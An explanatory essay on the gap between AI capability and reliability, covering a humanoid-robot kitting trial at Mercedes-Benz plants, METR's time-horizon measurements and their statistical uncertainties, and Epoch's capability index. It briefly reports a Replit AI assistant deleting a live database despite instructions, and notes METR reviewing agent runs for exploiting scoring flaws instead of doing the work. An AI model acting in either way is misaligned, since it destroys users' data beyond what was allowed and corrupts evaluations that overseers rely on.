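# Exponential growth in AI capabilities and the separate evidence needed for reliability

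## Capability, reliability and the inference from one to the other

The capability of an AI system is what it can do, at its best or on average. Its reliability is how dependably it does what people need from it, under stated conditions and over a stated amount of use. Developers measure capability constantly but reliability much less often, and on several measures capability is growing exponentially. Anyone deciding whether to let an AI system handle payments or machinery is therefore tempted to infer reliability from capability, and to assume that systems improving so quickly must be dependable by now or will be soon.

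A factory trial from November 2026 illustrates both capability and reliability. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had just released a model for controlling robots. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presented it as the laboratory's most capable model of that type. With the robot maker Apptronik and the carmaker Mercedes-Benz, the laboratory put humanoid robots on production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and packed them into the right containers, a job called kitting. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

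As a measure of capability, 96% is impressive. Loose parts lie at awkward angles, and the robot has to find one, grip it with a many-jointed hand and put it down in the order the line needs. According to the company's own figures in humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the laboratory's previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, picked objects up from a shelf 76.3% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time. Those were different tasks, so the comparison is loose. Some gains on single tasks are larger. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, lists success rates that rose from 0% to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox and from 0% to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

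A robot with a 96% success rate that makes 1,000 picks a day fails about 40 times a day. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in the first 17 picks is about even, and the chance of none in 100 picks is under 2%. The published accounts don't say whether the 96% is a rate per bracket, but if it is, about a third of ten-bracket kits contain a mistake. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) says the aim is to free technicians from repetitive kitting for more complex work, but a technician who must watch 1,000 picks to catch 40 bad ones has not gained much time. One online commenter quoted by 智东西 made the same complaint, that the remaining 4% is what counts on an assembly line.

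The number is good evidence that a humanoid robot can do this job, but poor evidence that the line can depend on it. None of this is a criticism of the trial, which was a proof of concept.

### What the words mean

Most evidence about AI capability comes from software rather than robots. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's database, over many steps to finish a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. TauBench, for instance, simulates requests to a customer-service desk. Researchers usually measure capability by an agent's average success rate, or accuracy, which is the share of benchmark tasks it completes.

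Engineers use "reliability" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. They mean the probability that a system performs its required function without failure, under stated conditions, for a stated amount of use. A claim of reliability is vague unless it specifies each part of this definition.

A system has a different reliability for each amount of use, which engineers may count in hours, flights or, for a robot, picks. When each use succeeds with the same probability *p* and failures are independent, the reliability over *n* uses is *pⁿ*, which falls as *n* grows. For the kitting robot, that gives 96% over one pick, about 50% over 17 picks and 1.7% over 100. Aviation therefore sets its targets for a stated amount of use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a goal of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

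The required function determines what counts as a failure, such as whether a robot that drops a bracket and picks it up again has failed or only lost time. The range of possible failures is much wider for software agents. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average success rate gives a formatting slip the same weight as a deleted file. They cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. On a benchmark, that would be one failed task among many, but for the database's owner it could outweigh a year of successes. Anyone setting a reliability target for such an agent would want a separate, much stricter limit for failures of that kind.

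A system's success rate also depends on the conditions in which it is used. Engineers describe these with an operational profile, which lists the inputs and circumstances that occur in use and how often each occurs. Suppose the robot succeeds on 98% of brackets that lie free in the bin and 78% of brackets that are tangled. If 90% of the brackets lie free, its overall success rate is 96%. If the same robot moves to a plant where half the brackets are tangled, the rate drops to 88%, which means 120 failures in 1,000 picks instead of 40, even though the robot hasn't changed. A success rate therefore applies to a system under a particular profile. This is also true of benchmark results, where the profile is the mix of tasks the designers chose.

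By these standards, the published result of the Mercedes-Benz trial is incomplete. DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the duration of the task or the pace of the line, according to another Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The number of attempts matters a good deal, because a score of 96% could mean 24 successes in 25 attempts or 960 in 1,000. With 25 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 80% to 99.9%, so the robot might fail between about 1 and 200 times in 1,000 picks. With 1,000 attempts, the interval narrows to between about 29 and 54 failures per 1,000 picks.

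### Repeated attempts at the same task

A single success rate also hides how the failures fall across tasks. Researchers bring this out by running an agent on the same task several times and computing one of two statistics, whose names look confusingly alike. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. If an agent solves a given task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, then for that task

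pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k = *p*ᵏ,

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. With one attempt the two are identical, and both equal ordinary accuracy. As *k* grows, pass@k can only rise or stay level, while pass^k can only fall or stay level.

Consider two imaginary agents that each score 60% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. The steady agent always solves the same 60 tasks and never solves the other 40. The erratic agent has a 60% chance on every task, every time. Five attempts per task separate them completely:

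| | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Erratic agent | 60% | 99% | 8% |

The erratic agent scores close to perfect on pass@5, because it solves almost every task at least once in five tries, but very poorly on pass^5, which requires all five tries to succeed. The right statistic depends on the use. Someone who can easily recognise a correct answer can let the agent try five times and keep an attempt that worked. A customer asking for a refund can't do this, because they ask once and get whatever the agent does that time.

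Real agents lie between these two, and accuracy alone does not show where. An agent with 60% accuracy and independent attempts can have a pass^5 anywhere from 8% to 60%. More generally, Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate.

Pass^k differs from reliability in the engineers' sense because it repeats one task, whereas a system in service meets a stream of different ones. If five tasks are drawn at random from a large pool like this benchmark and each agent gets one attempt at each, the steady agent has about an 8% chance of no failures, the same as the erratic agent. Its advantage appears only once somebody has learned which kinds of task it fails on and sends those elsewhere. That changes the operational profile, and on the new profile the steady agent never fails.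 This can't be done for the erratic agent, because it may fail on any task. Similarly, if the kitting robot's 4% failure rate came entirely from one awkward bracket, a worker could handle that bracket by hand, but if the failures were random, the line would need a check on every pick.

### Three readings of the inference

People who infer reliability from capability usually start with growth. The length of task that frontier models can complete has been doubling every few months, and benchmark scores keep rising. They conclude from this that people can rely on these systems now or will be able to soon. This inference can be read as any of three claims.

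One form of the inference is the causal claim that making a model more capable makes it more reliable. This is plausible on its face, since a model that understands a task better has fewer ways to get it wrong. Testing it properly would mean changing a model's capability while keeping other things fixed, for example by comparing a smaller and a larger model, built the same way, on the same tasks over many runs.

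Another version of the inference is only predictive, that more capable systems tend to be more reliable, whatever the reason. Perhaps the laboratories with the best models also test them most carefully. This correlation is enough for a buyer choosing between two agents. A developer needs a stronger connection, because training on tasks that resemble a benchmark can raise the score, and a correlation across last year's models gives no assurance that reliability will rise too.

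The strongest claim is that a sufficiently high capability score is enough by itself to justify deploying a system and relying on it for a given use. For this to be true, a system with that score must be as reliable as the use requires. An upward trend in reliability is not enough, because reliability could rise for years and still be below the required level.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose that greater capability causes greater reliability on any fixed task, but that companies respond to each better model by giving it harder work with less supervision. The causal claim is then true, but the more capable systems may fail as often in service as the ones they replaced. Or suppose that capability and reliability rise together only because both benefit from more careful engineering. Capability then predicts reliability until somebody raises capability by other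 means. The causal and predictive claims could also both be true while the sufficiency claim is false. If the next robot model raised the kitting rate from 96% to 98%, as forecast from its benchmark scores, the line would still have 20 failures a day.

Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability and capability as separate properties. In their view, a very able system may still be undependable, while a weaker one may be very dependable on the tasks within its reach. This conceptual argument leaves open how closely the two move together in practice. It also rests on a narrower definition of reliability than the engineers' one. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that accuracy broadly concerns how often a system fails, while reliability concerns how it fails. They designed their twelve metrics so that gains in accuracy would not automatically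 count as gains in reliability. Under the engineers' definition, a lower failure rate in service is a gain in reliability whatever the remaining failures look like. People using the two definitions could therefore disagree about whether an agent had become more reliable if its accuracy rose from 90% to 95% but its failures were still scattered at random.

Defenders of the sufficiency claim could reply that if accuracy gets high enough, how the few remaining failures behave may stop mattering. Rabanser and colleagues raise this objection to their own argument and accept it in principle, but for autonomous work where mistakes are costly, they want 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before they would set the other questions aside. On a line with 1,000 picks a day, 99.9% means one failure a day and 99.999% means one in 100 days. At 96%, the robot would need to cut its failures by a factor of 40 to reach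 99.9% and by a factor of 4,000 to reach 99.999%.

A capability score would also be enough to show reliability if the test that produced it was already a reliability test. If DeepMind ran the robots for 100,000 picks at Sindelfingen, with the line's usual mix of brackets and at its normal pace, the success rate would be direct evidence of how far that line could depend on them. That rate would apply to Kecskemét only if the brackets there arrived in much the same mix and condition.

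## How fast capability is growing and how the growth is measured

People who point to exponential growth in AI are usually thinking of a chart of models' time horizons from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR predicts the model will complete at a given success rate, normally 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a software task that would take a skilled person two hours.

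The horizon measures how hard a task is, and the model may need much less time to complete it. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents work at several times human speed on the tasks they complete. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, rather than as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share the problems out. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next fault.

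### From timed tasks to a horizon

To measure how long a task takes, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on tasks such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that decides whether the result passes. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They report that METR typically had about four human attempts per task, and that for 29% of the tasks it had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

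The people METR hires start each task without prior context, so they work more slowly than someone who already knows the project. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

An agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and each run counts as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR then fits a curve to the results. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, gives this formula for a model's chance of success on a task of length *t*:

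*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

With natural logarithms, this is the same as *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ). The parameter *h* is the 50% horizon, because when *t* equals *h*, the ratio *t*/*h* is 1 and the chance of success is one half. The parameter β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model succeeds 67% of the time on tasks half as long as its horizon and 33% of the time on tasks twice as long. If β is 2, those figures become 80% and 20%.

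For each model, METR picks the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. It then plots *h* on a logarithmic scale against the model's release date, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. METR doesn't use release dates to calculate the horizons, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, the exponential growth is an empirical finding and not a consequence of the method.

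Like an accuracy score, a horizon does not show how consistently an agent performs when it repeats a task. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In METR's data, it passed every run on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, all the runs passed or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent and task length alone set the odds. An agent that fails a task once is therefore more likely to fail it again than would be expected from its horizon.

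### Doubling times

METR's original paper, from March 2025, found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the doubling times from the two sets:

| Models released | March 2025 tasks | January 2026 tasks |
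|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

These differences in doubling time compound into larger differences in annual growth. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year. One that doubles every 131 days, or 4.3 months, grows almost sevenfold, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold.

Changing the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, although the models were mostly the same. On the new tasks, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. For the period since 2019, the doubling times from the old and new tasks are similar, partly because METR reused the scores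 of the three oldest models instead of retesting them.

The doubling time is also shorter when the window covers only recent models, which may mean that growth is speeding up. In the 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would have reached infinity at a finite date. In a January note on the limits of the metric, METR (2026) accepts that an AI able to do everything people can would have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so there is an argument that growth must eventually outpace any exponential, but there is little data on when or how sharply the curve would bend.

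Forecasters who relied on the long-run trend have had to raise their forecasts. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. The record at the time was about five hours, set by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By early March the next version, Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

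### The November 2026 update

By then METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the strongest models, which could already do most of the set. Its longest tasks took people less than 30 hours. When METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update covers publicly available models, concentrates on skills that matter for AI research and development, and adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that on these measurements recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks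 that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That pace is about tenfold a year. A working week is around 40 hours, the top of the range Cotra had given in January.

The three doubling times of 7, 4.3 and 3.6 months each come from a different set of tasks, and the first covers a much longer period, so the shrinking figures are not a measured acceleration. The January tasks had already given a doubling time of under three months for models released since 2024. The update used tasks long enough to measure further growth, and it shows that the growth continued.

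METR also tested the models on work that calls for judgement, where they did worse. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Faisal adds that OpenAI found the same gap in its own data.

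A plausible reason for the difference is how models are trained. Much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and a reward signal strengthens whatever worked. Developers can do this at enormous scale in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. It is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer was good, such as when choosing a research direction. A program could score almost every task in METR's older sets, so those sets drew on the kind of work where training is easiest. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised by the shortfall.

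A week-long horizon therefore describes performance on well-specified tasks with checkable answers. In its January note, METR adds that every task in the older set was self-contained, whereas most human projects lasting months involve working with others. None of the tasks involved back-and-forth between the agent and a person. METR writes that there would be no right answer as to whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets a manager's feedback on a three-year project, or could do the project with no feedback.

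### A second yardstick and the choice of units

The research group Epoch AI instead measures progress by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), on which models can be compared over time. The index is based on item-response theory, a statistical idea from educational testing. Examiners can use pupils' answers to estimate the pupils' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, even if the pupils sat different papers. The ECI treats models as pupils and benchmarks as exam papers, so the scale can continue after any single benchmark has become too easy. A drawback is that an index point, unlike an hour of work, has no everyday meaning.

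On this scale the frontier has risen in a nearly straight line. In September 2026 Epoch put the rise at about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its newsletter of 11 November, Epoch reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, against 169 for the previous best, GPT-6 Astra. That gain equals about four months of growth at the trend rate. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly ties with Fable 5.2, and the two lead the index. However, when Hong (2026) tried both models on Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

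One respected measure of frontier AI is growing exponentially and another linearly, but the two are consistent. In item-response theory, the log-odds of success depend on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. METR's formula has the same form, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty. If ability rises by the same amount every month, so does log *h*, which means *h* doubles at regular intervals.

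Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to calculate an ability score for each model that didn't involve hours or minutes, then rescaled the scores to fit METR's chart. The rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's time horizons. The researchers think METR may be measuring an abstract ability on a scale that happens to be labeled in hours.

"Exponential" therefore describes capability in one choice of units, and there are others. Take an imaginary series of models whose horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, with β fixed at 1:

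| Month | Horizon | Doublings so far | Success on a four-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 20% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 | 50% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 4 | 80% |
| 24 | 64 hours | 6 | 94% |

All three columns describe the same progress. The horizon grows exponentially, the count of doublings grows linearly, and the success rate on a given task climbs and then flattens out. The horizon in hours is useful for judging what new work a model might take on. A company that already uses a model for one kind of four-hour task would learn more from the last column, where the final fourfold increase in the horizon raises the success rate by only 14 percentage points.

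### Whether progress has sped up

In November 2026 METR also published a study of progress inside Anthropic, which gave it access to internal training metrics, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary on the study titled *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. Doubling the rate of progress would make the line on an index like Epoch's twice as steep and halve the doubling time on METR's chart.

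The study's most concrete figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's own index, on which scores have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and that the rate otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

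Outsiders can check little of this. The terms of access let Anthropic remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR says that most of the evidence it found most informative was removed. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The missing evidence matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold of "dramatic acceleration", defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the study as evidence that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, though she writes in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted version.

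In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to the news site Decrypt. The two companies use different indexes and may be progressing differently. Google DeepMind's position has since shifted. In an interview published at the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

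Others doubt that benchmark trends describe work inside the laboratories. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converted ECI scores into METR-style horizons and compared them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

### How firm the estimates are

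The estimate for any single model is very uncertain. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or over a year of progress at the recent pace.

METR's March note attributes most of this to the choice of tasks, especially the small number of long ones. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five. A few tasks can change the result substantially. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that it had made public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 dropped from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop merely reflects noise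 in the estimates.

METR also made a mistake in fitting the curves. Its procedure penalized large values of β, a common technique called regularization, which made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong model passes most of the available tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near or beyond the longest of them, and making the curve shallower moves that crossing to even longer tasks. METR removed the effect on 3 March 2026, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. The error had also tended to make weaker models' horizons too short, so growth looked a little faster than it was. The correction is small compared with the trend, since a 20% cut is about a third of one doubling.

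Failures on easy tasks can also lengthen a model's estimated horizon, and these are the failures that someone relying on the model would most want to rule out. When METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though that would have been a better performance. The formula assumes near-certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. The other curves METR tried lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

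The human times are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include some whose length METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. Most of these adjustments lower the estimates for recent models, and most stay within the published intervals.

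Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption, that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. They replaced METR's straight line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data. They found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally big on the chart. Their curve also predicted results on held-out tasks better than the version of METR's method they used for comparison. It changes the estimates most for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, in some cases moving them outside METR's intervals.

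They do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but they worry that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line on longer tasks. If difficulty leveled off again for tasks of 50 to 500 hours, a model's horizon could grow quickly with little real improvement. If difficulty rose steeply instead, real improvement could look like stagnation.

The estimated growth rate has proved more stable than the horizons themselves. At the end of November, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, this time including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor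 of 2.3 either way.

If every human completion time is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, which on a logarithmic scale shifts the whole line up without changing its slope. A forecaster mainly needs the slope. But a manager deciding whether to give a model a particular six-hour job needs the horizon itself, and a factor of 2.3 in either direction puts a 12-hour horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

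An error that grew with task length would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suggests, for example, that METR may have had stronger people working on the harder tasks, though this can't be checked with the public data. If so, their times would be shorter than a typical professional's, the newest models' estimated horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be even shorter than METR's estimate.

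## What the growth curves imply for success rates of 80%, 99% and above

A manager delegating a six-hour job usually wants much better than an even chance that it will be completed. In its January note, METR warns against assuming that a model can be given every task shorter than its 50% horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The curve METR fits to each model gives a horizon for any success rate. If the curve keeps the same shape from one model to the next, the horizons at all success rates grow at the same rate. But for high success rates, both the horizon estimates and the assumption of a constant shape depend on a part of the curve where METR has little data.

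### One formula, several curves

In METR's formula, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ), where *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Solving for *t* gives the task length at which a model succeeds with probability *p*:

*p*-horizon = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

At a 50% success rate the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is *h*. The bracket is 1/4 at 80% and 1/99 at 99%. A shallow curve has a small β, which makes the exponent large and the horizons at high success rates much shorter.

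Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was the strongest model METR had measured by March 2026. METR put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, and its 80% horizon works out at about 1 hour 10 minutes. That is a tenth as long, which implies a β of about 0.6. The same curve gives horizons of 18 minutes at 90%, 5 minutes at 95% and 19 seconds at 99%. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, like the best ones in METR's November update, the same slope would give a 99% horizon of about a minute.

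The estimate that a model can do only 19 seconds of work with 99% success is an extrapolation, and other reasonable curves give very different answers. The figure seems oddly short for a model that could do a day and a half of skilled work with 50% success.

The simplest alternative comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that it runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the horizon at success rate *p* is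 *h* × ln(*p*)/ln(0.5), which is about a third of *h* at 80% and a seventieth at 99%. For Opus 4.6, that means nearly 4 hours at 80% and about 10 minutes at 99%.

When Ord proposed this, it fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter fewer. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, not far from the predicted third. In February 2026, however, Ord (2026), in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave the hypothesis up. Another researcher had fitted a Weibull curve, which adds a shape parameter κ:

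*p* = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ)

Here *s* sets the time scale. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. The estimates of κ for AI models clustered around 0.6, and every one was significantly below 1.

METR tried the Weibull curve too, along with about ten other fits. In one, all models share a single slope. In another, no model can exceed 99.5% on any task, however short. The table compares some of these for Opus 4.6. (For the three alternatives METR fitted, the 50% and 80% horizons come from undoing a noise correction in METR's published results. The last two columns follow from each curve's formula.)

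| Curve | 50% | 80% | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard curve | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 19 s | 0.4 s |
| Same, one slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 2 min | 8 s |
| Same, with a 99.5% ceiling | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 17 min | 11 s | none |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 8 s | 0.07 s |
| Constant hazard | 12 h | 3 h 51 min | 10 min | 1 min |

The 50% horizons differ by a factor of 1.4 and the 99% horizons by a factor of about 80. The data count against the constant hazard, because its 80% horizon is more than three times METR's, while the 80% horizons from the reasonable fits METR tried differ by only about a factor of two. The data are much less useful for choosing among the other curves. METR tested its fits by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the hidden results. The shared slope did best, with the Weibull curve and most versions of the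 standard curve close behind. That slightly favours a 99% horizon of 2 minutes over one of 8 seconds, but the test averages over tasks of every length, so it is weak evidence about the 99% horizon.

METR also tried a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% success extremely slowly as tasks get shorter. Such a curve can match METR's standard one exactly at 20%, 50% and 80% and still give a 99% horizon of less than a billionth of a billionth of a second. That figure is implausible, but it shows that curves can agree at middling success rates and differ enormously near 100%. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) illustrates the same point on a different set of problems, where exponential and logistic curves ranked the models similarly and gave similar 50% horizons.

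Ord reports that the Weibull curve can put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve predicts. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he accepts that the data can't settle which curve is right and calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

One remedy is to count failures directly instead of relying on the curve. METR estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the 228 in its whole January set. The tasks and their scoring would also have to be nearly perfect. If 2% of the tasks were broken or unfair, a flawless model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

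METR's results on short tasks fit the standard curve badly because models occasionally fail easy ones. When METR recalculated without those failures, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. From those two figures, the formula gives a 99% horizon of around 5 minutes. But in the altered data the model never fails a task shorter than 15 minutes, so the formula is off by a factor of about three even where the right answer is known.

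Even the 80% horizon is open to dispute. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, pointed out that tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so "80% success" can refer to a task of typical difficulty or to one drawn at random. Hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's model gave an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks and under 1 minute on random ones, compared with METR's published figure of 15 minutes.

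Two of METR's researchers replied that METR's curve averages over all the tasks at each length, so it should come closer to the random-task figure than Moss had claimed. Moss conceded that METR's method does not compute the typical-task figure but doubted that it gives the random-task figure either. One of the METR researchers had built a similar model, and its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so low because Moss had included tasks whose human times were only estimates, which makes difficulty look more varied than it is. Someone deciding what to delegate needs the random-task figure, which on this evidence could be several times longer or shorter than the published 80% horizon.

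### The case that growth brings reliability

The optimistic argument is about growth, so uncertainty about today's level doesn't refute it. If β stays the same from model to model, the ratio between any two horizons is fixed, so all horizons double together. On METR's curve for Opus 4.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/2,250 of the 50% horizon, a gap of about 11 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 99% horizon should reach Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours about 40 months after that model, or around the middle of 2029.

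Faster growth also makes the choice of curve matter less. Under a constant hazard the same catch-up takes 6 doublings, or 22 months. With the shared slope it takes 8 doublings, and with METR's Weibull fit about 12, or 44 months. An 80-fold disagreement about the present becomes a disagreement of less than two years about the date. (With the older seven-month doubling time, the range would be roughly three and a half to seven years.)

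The argument looks strongest for a task of fixed length. On METR's curve, Opus 4.6 has about an 81% chance of completing a one-hour task. With β at 0.6, a tenfold rise in the horizon divides the odds of failure by about four. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold a year, so success on one-hour tasks should reach roughly 95% after one year, 98.6% after two and 99.6% after three.

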